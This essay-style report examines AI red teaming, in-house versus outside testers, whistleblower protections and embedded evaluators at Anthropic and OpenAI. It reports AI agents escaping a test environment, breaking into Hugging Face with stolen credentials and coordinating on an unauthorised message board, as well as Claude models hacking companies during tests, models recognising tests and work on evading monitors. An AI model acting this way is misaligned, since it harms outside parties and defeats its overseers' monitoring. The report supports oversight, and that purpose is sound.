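Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, when few people outside the armed forces and computer security used the term. At first the team mostly looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that could cause programs such as image classifiers to make mistakes. Both tasks fitted the older meaning of red teaming because the testers imitated an attacker.

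In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hired several hundred crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks) to talk to the company's early models. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the workers had no special training and were told to "make the AI behave badly". They also judged whether their own attempts had succeeded. Ganguli's team found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while other models showed no clear trend. The crowdworkers were outside testers, but Anthropic's employees chose the task and the models and analysed the results.

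OpenAI invited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Most came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. OpenAI's staff first guessed which risks were greatest, had the experts test those, and adjusted the plan as results came in. Gillespie and colleagues write that experts in such partnerships often receive free use of a model, job opportunities or prestige instead of money.

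The term spread quickly after that. In August 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers, including some children, attacked the leading language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times and required developers of the riskiest models to share their test results with the government. President Trump later revoked the order.

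Feffer and colleagues compared six of these early exercises, using information the organisers had made public. In the table, "API" means an interface that lets a tester send a model messages and get replies without seeing how the model works inside.

| System | Organiser | Testers | Access and time | Findings public at the time of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | API only, limited time | All 38,961 attacks |
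| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Invited experts | Several rounds, few time limits | Some examples |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Other language models | Usually needs full access to the model | Some examples |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | National security experts | One round, few time limits | No specific examples |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Subject experts | Several rounds, few time limits | No specific examples |
| Several companies' models | DEF CON | Volunteers | API only, limited time | No specific examples |

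The organisers who used experts set few time limits but did not disclose what the work cost, while those who used crowdworkers usually disclosed the cost. There was no standard for what any of them should report. Some had good reasons to publish little, but readers could not tell whether an organiser had left out examples because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

### More kinds of harm, fewer parts of the system

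In most of the six exercises the testers had a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and only a few had a specific one, such as finding risks to national security. Developers hoped a broad goal would produce more varied attacks, since nobody could list everything that might go wrong. Feffer and colleagues also surveyed the research literature and the public comments NIST had received on red teaming, and found no agreement on what it covers, how to organise it or how to tell whether it has succeeded. In their view it can be useful inside a company, but offering it to regulators as the answer to every worry about a model "verges on security theater".

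Gillespie and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, stress that their essay rests on no new study and no internal information. They describe how red teaming has come to include provoking a model into hateful, pornographic, biased or wrong replies. Ordinary users can get such replies by accident, so a tester who seeks them may be imitating a customer rather than an enemy. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harmful. People disagree about when a joke becomes hateful, though everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to release a bank's payments. When a company's own staff decide what is harmful, the test measures the model against the company's values.

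*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that the practice has become too narrow. According to the paper, red teams once questioned whole plans, including whether a project should go ahead, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. It recommends that they examine every stage from the first idea to the system's retirement, and include the people and software around the model. The argument draws on history and earlier writing and includes no count of what AI red teams do.

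The two complaints are compatible because AI red teams look for many more kinds of bad outcome than the Air Force's testers did in Multics, but often examine a smaller part of the system. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A team that only read the agents' replies to awkward questions would have learned little about whether the test environment could contain them.

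The wider meaning also makes it easier for a company to say truthfully that a red team has tested its product. Red teaming can now mean a week spent looking for rude replies or a month spent trying to make an agent act against its owner. Only the second involves an adversary, and a product that passes the first test has given almost no evidence of how it would do in the second.

### What in-house testers do now

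Large developers have well-known red teams whose only job is to attack the company's products. Gillespie and colleagues point out that much other testing happens in product groups, legal departments, and teams that deal with abuse or "responsible AI". Developers also contract out some of the work, often overseas, and smaller companies may hire new firms that specialise in AI safety testing.

Red teaming at an AI developer involves much more than typing hostile questions. Three former OpenAI employees describe their old jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026. Mikita Balesni evaluated whether models pursued goals their developers had not intended. Jasmine Wang helped to lead a programme of "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Tomek Korbak looked for the cause of a drop in "chain-of-thought monitorability"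 in OpenAI's Astra models. This is the degree to which somebody can tell what a model is about to do by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Korbak and Balesni also helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Not all of this is strictly red teaming, but it affects what a red team can find. If testers can no longer follow a model's reasoning, they may see it behave well without knowing whether it did so because it detected that it was being tested.

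Developers publish much of what they disclose about such work in "system cards", reports that accompany new models. Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for people planning a red team exercise, and the same questions are a good way to read a system card:

- Which version of the model did the testers attack, and which safeguards were switched on?
- How many testers were employees, how many were outsiders, and what did each group stand to gain?
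- How much time and computing power did they have?
- Who received the full findings, and why did the company withhold or delay any of them?
- Who was responsible for the repairs, and how did anyone check that they worked?

The first question has become more important because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that these models may not have had much safety testing and that companies often run them without safeguards. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the tests published before a release therefore may not represent how the company has used the model. Chan did not say which incidents this had caused, but OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic acknowledged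 that its Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

Testers may have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, since a filter could stop the model before it shows what it can do. Testing without safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be, while testing with them shows how well they contain it. Readers of a system card need both results. Testing without safeguards also requires stronger containment than OpenAI and Anthropic used.

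### The case for employees

Employees can begin testing before a model is ready for release. Outside experts usually get access through an API, sometimes to a version without safeguards, and often when the model is nearly finished. An employee can test an early version and ask the person who trained it about a strange result the same day. Korbak's work on monitorability shows why this access matters. An outsider with an API might notice that a model's reasoning had become harder to follow, but would probably need the training records and several versions of the model to find out why.

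This argument is stronger when a developer uses its models internally. If a model can cause damage while only the company's staff are using it, a test shortly before release comes too late. Somebody has to test the model as soon as it can act, when most outsiders may not know it exists. The developer could let outsiders test it at that stage, but would have to do so for every important version.

Employees are also more likely than contractors to still be there when engineers repair a flaw, so they can repeat the attack after the repair and again on the next model. In-house teams can build up a collection of past failures and notice when an old one returns, which over the years may be more useful than any single clever attack.

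Some findings, such as working instructions for a weapon, are too dangerous to share widely. Anthropic's experts on national security risks did not publish specific examples from Claude 2. Each additional organisation that holds such material gives thieves another target. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. Developers have had security failures too, so keeping fewer copies reduces the risk but does not guarantee that the developer's own copy is safe.

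The last advantage is that in-house testers can get things fixed. The red team at the Federal Aviation Administration reported to officials who had to persuade airlines to act, whereas a tester at an AI company can go directly to the engineers responsible. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitoring systems, which had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. The replay is a sign that the company was working on the problem, but it is weaker evidence that the monitors will catch the next incident, because the engineers who built them already knew what this one looked like.

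A company also has commercial reasons to want the truth from its testers. Gillespie and colleagues note that business customers are asking for chatbots that behave predictably, and that a company that can provide them could win a large share of the market. False reassurance from a red team doesn't help the company's managers if a customer then finds the flaw.

### How candid developers have been

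In January 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. The examples included an image generator with a gender bias, a chatbot's replies to a user in distress, and an outdated component in a video-processing product. The last is a conventional security flaw that a penetration tester might find in any software. The team concluded that the work of making AI systems secure will never be finished, a conclusion unlikely to help Microsoft's sales. But the team chose which cases to describe, and the examples do not name the products, so customers can't tell whether a flaw was in something they had bought.

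The disclosures of 2026 were more damaging to the companies. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that showed its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. In September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Anthropic described three intrusions by its own models. These were accidents, not red team findings, but companies that wanted to hide every failure would not have published them in such detail.

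In the first case, however, OpenAI was under pressure to disclose. Hugging Face had already announced an attack by an AI agent when OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. A company gains little by keeping quiet about an accident when the victim can go to the press. A flaw that an in-house tester finds and nobody exploits has no victim, so the company's record of disclosing accidents is a poor guide to how often it publishes such flaws.

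### Flaws that one side found first

Outside testers have found flaws that employees missed. METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where its tester worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both companies' own engineers could have attacked these systems first. The testers' success is probably due in part to the same second-mover advantage that outsiders had over the designers of machine-learning defences. They also worked inside the companies with permission, so their success supports bringing in people new to the systems but doesn't justify excluding employees.

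Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from House Democrats that cites The New York Times and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). If this account is right, the employees had identified the weakness that later kept OpenAI from noticing the break-in, at a time when people outside the company could hardly have known how it monitored its tests.

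Neither kind of case is a fair comparison, because employees and outsiders did not test the same system with the same access and amount of time. Successes by in-house testers are also harder to count, because a developer that catches a flaw before release has little reason to announce that an outside team had tested the same model and missed it.

### The case against employees

The warning about monitoring is also a recent example of what can go wrong after an employee finds a problem. According to the same letter, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This account passed through a newspaper and politicians who were criticising the company, and it may leave out other reasons the executives had. But the pressure it describes is familiar from other industries. The person who can order a repair has often also promised a release date, so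 a tester's direct access to decision makers helps only if they are willing to delay the release.

Deadlines also limit outside testers, who may get access only a week before the release. But if their contract allows it, they can say publicly afterwards that a week was too short. An employee who did so would be criticising her own managers in public.

Many employees own shares in the company or have a right to them, so a serious finding that delays a release can cost testers and their colleagues money. This disincentive to report flaws should be weaker for flaws that would soon come to light, because a public disaster would also hurt the share price. It should be strongest for flaws that might surface only years later, or that would harm people who are neither customers nor investors.

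Shares can also discourage testers from speaking out after they leave. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had told some departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the promise not to criticise. The company said it had never cancelled any vested equity. Even so, the original terms would have given employees who read them good reason to hesitate before speaking.

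A developer's testers may share its assumptions, though this is hard to document. Gillespie and colleagues compare AI red teaming to early social media, when platforms asked their own engineers to judge harmful content and often underestimated the harm to women and to ethnic and sexual minorities. They note that employees usually know how a model works but may know little about its users' languages, laws and cultures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites earlier findings that most tests of language models are in English. Even if a company hires linguists and lawyers, its testers will still have learned from colleagues which risks to take seriously. People who work at AI companies seem to accept some of this. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents, who included staff of leading developers, agreed that companies should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful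 models.

Finally, the employer controls what its testers publish. According to Fortune (2024), Miles Brundage, a policy adviser who left OpenAI in October 2024, wrote that the company had increasingly limited what he could say in published research. He also thought that outsiders often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from inside the industry. So an employee's warning may fail to persuade readers even when it hurts the employer.

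A dispute over OpenAI's economic research raised the same problem of control. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham, a departing researcher, accused the company of holding back unwelcome work. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was itself putting AI into the world, people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them. OpenAI denied suppressing research. Kwon's argument reasonably describes what companies do, and it is also a good reason not to treat a company's publications as a complete record of what its staff have found.

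Chan reaches a similar conclusion about safety. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters, though he had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The case attracted attention because Korbak and Balesni had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had asked METR to conduct independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. METR published a detailed report in late August.

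OpenAI has given only general reasons for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on information. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company added on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

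The three former employees give different accounts of their own cases. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In the open letter, Korbak and colleagues say that nobody had handled such an investigation before and that the company was still writing its rules during it. He tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time.

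Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests.

Wang's case seems unrelated to outside evaluators. OpenAI told her that she had opened an executive's email. She replies that the company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed that access despite her request. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

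The three also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that published an article in September about concerns over monitoring Astra. They say the article damaged their work.

House Democrats later wrote in a letter that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three after looking through their personal phones. The company had reportedly discovered that when they wrote to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time, they had set the messaging app Signal to delete the messages automatically. People use disappearing messages for many innocent reasons, including to protect secrets from hackers. But once the messages are deleted, a company can't use them to find out what its employees told outsiders, and employees can't use them to prove they said nothing improper.

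The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Yet METR could not have investigated the break-in without learning nonpublic information, so in Korbak's case the dispute may be about which facts he had permission to share, and how. He and OpenAI could both be sincere if the rules were unclear. The written policies in force that summer and the surviving messages would probably resolve most of the dispute. OpenAI has published neither, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail.

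The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. A tester who hears that colleagues lost their jobs for breaking a rule, but not which rule, may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is plausible. If OpenAI has strong evidence of misconduct, it would help its remaining testers by explaining, without naming anyone, what kind of conduct broke its rules.

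The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not ended that work by 22 October, when METR published its findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", although whether the three were whistleblowers is in dispute.

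### What whistleblower law covers

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can release a poorly tested model without breaking any law. In 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter about this gap. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account.

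California closed part of the gap in January 2026, when its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect. The law forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

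The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most in-house testers of dangerous capabilities, but probably not invited experts or hired crowdworkers. It also covers only reports made to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem, which excludes reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. It may not cover reports of serious problems that fall well short of a catastrophe, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

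SB 53 covers the two employees' warning to OpenAI's executives about monitoring, provided that they reasonably believed the danger was great enough. It probably does not cover conversations with METR or Redwood Research. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR, the law would probably not help him, even if everything he said was true and important. He might have other claims, for instance if the company had authorised the conversations.

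A tester at an AI company therefore has much less freedom than the director of the Pentagon's test office, who has a legal duty to report to Congress. The tester can report a grave danger to the authorities, but she needs her employer's permission to tell the public or an outside expert about anything less serious. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would place little burden on the company, protect testers who follow them, and help the company identify those who don't.

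## Outside testers admitted by AI developers

Outside experts need an AI company's permission to see its unreleased work or discuss it with employees. Until 2026, companies gave this permission mostly for short tests of nearly finished models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work on the developer's premises or in its systems with some of the access that staff have.

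### Short tests before a release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Some groups ran their own tests on an early version of a model. Specialists in subjects such as biology tried it on realistic tasks and filled in surveys. Other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's experiments. For example, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI's staff retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so the reviewers read the methods and results instead, and OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments.

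*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's voluntary agreements with two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI reported that both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. They received early versions of the model as well as the candidates for release.

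The developer decided how much each group saw. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the British institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which made it harder to tell whether GPT-5 had recognised the test. Some outside reviewers had less than a week with a model before its release, others had more than twenty working days, and some had no access until the model was public.

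OpenAI's contracts gave it a great deal of control over what outside testers could publish. The excerpts it released in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing anything. They treat the output of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential, so a tester who was refused approval could not have explained how the contract allowed the refusal. OpenAI did approve reports by METR and Apollo Research, and it says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but readers could not tell how many findings it had not approved.

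### Researchers without an invitation

Researchers who test a released model without being invited avoid these restrictions. But a company's terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, so these researchers risk losing their accounts or receiving a lawyer's letter.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and company reporting programmes that promise legal protection to people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It also proposed a shared way to pass reports on, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others.

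Such a promise requires little of a company and would remove one reason for researchers to keep quiet. It would not stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action, nor would it let anybody test a model that only the developer's staff can use.

### What tests of a finished model miss

OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on or before 11 July 2026, during a test inside the company. They exploited a vulnerability to run their own code, collected login credentials and moved through the network. The attack lasted several days. The agents coordinated it on an unauthorised shared "message board", according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

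Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that the older arrangement came too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, makes three points:

- A model can do damage while only the company is using it, sometimes long before release.
- The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Somebody who tests the model from outside can't see those.
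- Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates the first two problems. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, outsiders who tested the finished product with those safeguards on might have found nothing wrong, and their report would have been accurate about the product.

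It is harder to know whether embedded evaluators would have prevented the break-in. METR had already examined agents used inside four companies, including OpenAI, between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The break-in came four months later. METR may have had no chance to see the system involved, and a one-month visit could reveal little about what a company would set up in July. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it made its argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

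After the incident, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done and why. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigation provided a useful second account of the incident, though six days is not long to check whether a company has handed over all the relevant records.

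### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for other companies.

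Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members had company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

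Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to remove sensitive information, so METR may be able to publish a verdict but not the reasons for it, as happened in November.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company that builds models faster has less time to test each one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March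 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The agreement allowed METR to reveal the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

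Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the missing details could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety commitments, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The explanation is plausible, since a competitor would want the secrets of faster research. But outsiders can't test it, and the same clause could be used to remove evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR's right to say that something is missing helps a good deal, because it lets readers know that hidden evidence exists and what it concerns, which they could not have known under OpenAI's 2025 contracts. They still can't tell whether that evidence would have led them to METR's conclusion, and METR's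 own team was not unanimous.

METR's access to the private version of an Anthropic document exposed one gap between what the company knew and what it published. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

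METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

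The November reports are only a partial test of embedded evaluation. METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced the new access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's proposal on 12 September by promising employee-like access too. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles cover whether the company's safety cases hold up, whether its safeguards survive attack, and how agents behave under realistic conditions. Developers would get time to fix flaws before publication and could ask for redactions.

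On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has described its agreement in the most detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week pilot that should go roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI and Transluce agree on a question. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend.
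2. OpenAI reviews and approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.
3. From early December the team works on site, on OpenAI's devices. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff have, and read their unedited reasoning. It also sees selected tests, records of earlier runs and safety-case documents.
4. If the team wants more, it asks, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
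5. OpenAI reads the report before publication and can request the removal of non-public information.
6. Transluce publishes its findings about released models. The agreement forbids it to publish results about internal-only ones.

A complete copy goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. Transluce can take disputes to the same committee.

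The ban on publishing internal-only results is the most restrictive of these terms. If the team found that an internal model deceives its overseers and a released model does not, the committee would learn of the deception, but the public report would cover only the released model and might look reassuring. The report therefore gives readers no basis for conclusions about the models OpenAI is using privately, which are the ones that worried Apollo after the Hugging Face incident.

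The committee could act on what it reads if it is willing to. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has long criticized OpenAI and opposed its restructuring, sees early signs that the non-profit does not exercise enough oversight. Its concern about the arrangement is reasonable. As the Federal Aviation Administration's red team discovered, a second reader helps only if willing to act on the findings, even if that delays a release.

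Apollo's pilot is larger. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, well within the range that teams once spent breaking into an operating system. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have done so while OpenAI's staff were using them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

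*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's unusual terms for talking to OpenAI staff. Apollo cannot publish what an engineer mentions informally, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is sensible, but an unfavourable finding may also contain confidential information, and the two sides could then disagree about why OpenAI wants it redacted.

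METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like ordinary contract work.

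### The terms compared

The table shows grades for the two companies' arrangements on each of the seven kinds of independence. The grades are a judgement based on the published terms, and most of the work at OpenAI has only just begun.

| Kind of independence | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong: METR controls its methods and conclusions | Partial: Transluce can use some of its own tools, but mainly reviews OpenAI's tests |
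| Managerial | Partial: METR decides what to ask for, and Anthropic can refuse | Partial: the company agrees the scope, and METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Financial | Partial: no payment, but free use of models | Partial: Transluce and METR take no payment, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Selection | Weak: Anthropic chose METR | Weak: OpenAI chose all four and approves Transluce's individual staff |
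| Access | Strong since October, if it matches the description | Partial: selected models, records and contacts |
| Publication | Partial: no veto, but redactions that METR can disclose | Partial: similar redactions, plus a ban on Transluce's results about internal-only models |
| Protection | Weak: no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement | Weak: Transluce can appeal to a board committee, but nothing guarantees another contract |

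The arrangements in both columns are weak on selection and protection, where the regulator's team in the earlier comparison did best. Anthropic's arrangement looks better on access, but METR has published much less detail about its terms than Transluce. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. That will let readers compare evaluations and make it harder for companies to describe every invited tester as "independent". But documented restrictions still apply, so Transluce can fully keep its promise of transparency and yet be unable to tell the public what it found in an internal model.

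### Which of this work is red teaming

Much of embedded evaluators' work involves no attack. For METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, experts read documents and checked whether an argument followed from its evidence. METR's study of research speed combined interviews with statistics, and its work on the Hugging Face break-in was an accident investigation. In each case the evaluators depended on the records the company gave them.

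The clearest examples of red teaming by outsiders were METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026 and a similar exercise at OpenAI that autumn. A tester tried to get past the monitors and could demonstrate each success. Part of Apollo's pilot will also be adversarial, since it tries to provoke models into subversion. METR's study of OpenAI's training run will include some adversarial work too, because METR can design experiments to bring out hidden misbehaviour. Transluce will mostly examine other people's tests, though it can run a few of its own.

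Reviews and attacks have different weaknesses. A reviewer who sees only documents selected by a company may approve a well-reasoned argument that rests on the wrong facts. An attacker can expose a flaw in a monitor regardless of what is in the documents, but one who fails might want them to judge whether the failure means anything. The security evaluators of the 1980s had evidence from both documents and attacks, and they also had a duty to grade the system.

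This difference also makes redaction matter more for reviews than for attacks. If METR publishes only that it got past a monitor, the public still learns a definite fact, and Anthropic's engineers can repeat the attack and fix the flaw. An estimate of research speed, published alone, is an opinion that readers can't check. A company that wants outsiders to believe its good news therefore needs to release more evidence from reviews than from attacks.

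### Ties and restrictions

The harshest critic of METR's role is SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to comparing METR with bank supervisors, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot turn away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges considers these ties the most serious problem and thinks they would disqualify an accountant.

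METR is also small. It has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges adds, as the least important point, that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

Gyges wrote this in September, before the November reports. METR has since said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold and had hidden most of the best evidence. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would probably have chosen milder words. But METR might be less blunt about a finding that threatened the whole relationship, and a friendly evaluator can be candid about small faults while missing a large one. METR had also previously said that it did not claim to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight, so part of the dispute is about how Amodei described METR.

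The objection that there are too few testers applies less to finding flaws than to showing that there are none. Karger and Schell broke into Multics with less than half of one person's time. Two or three outside testers at Anthropic could well find something serious, but they can't examine enough of a company that size to offer much reassurance if they find nothing.

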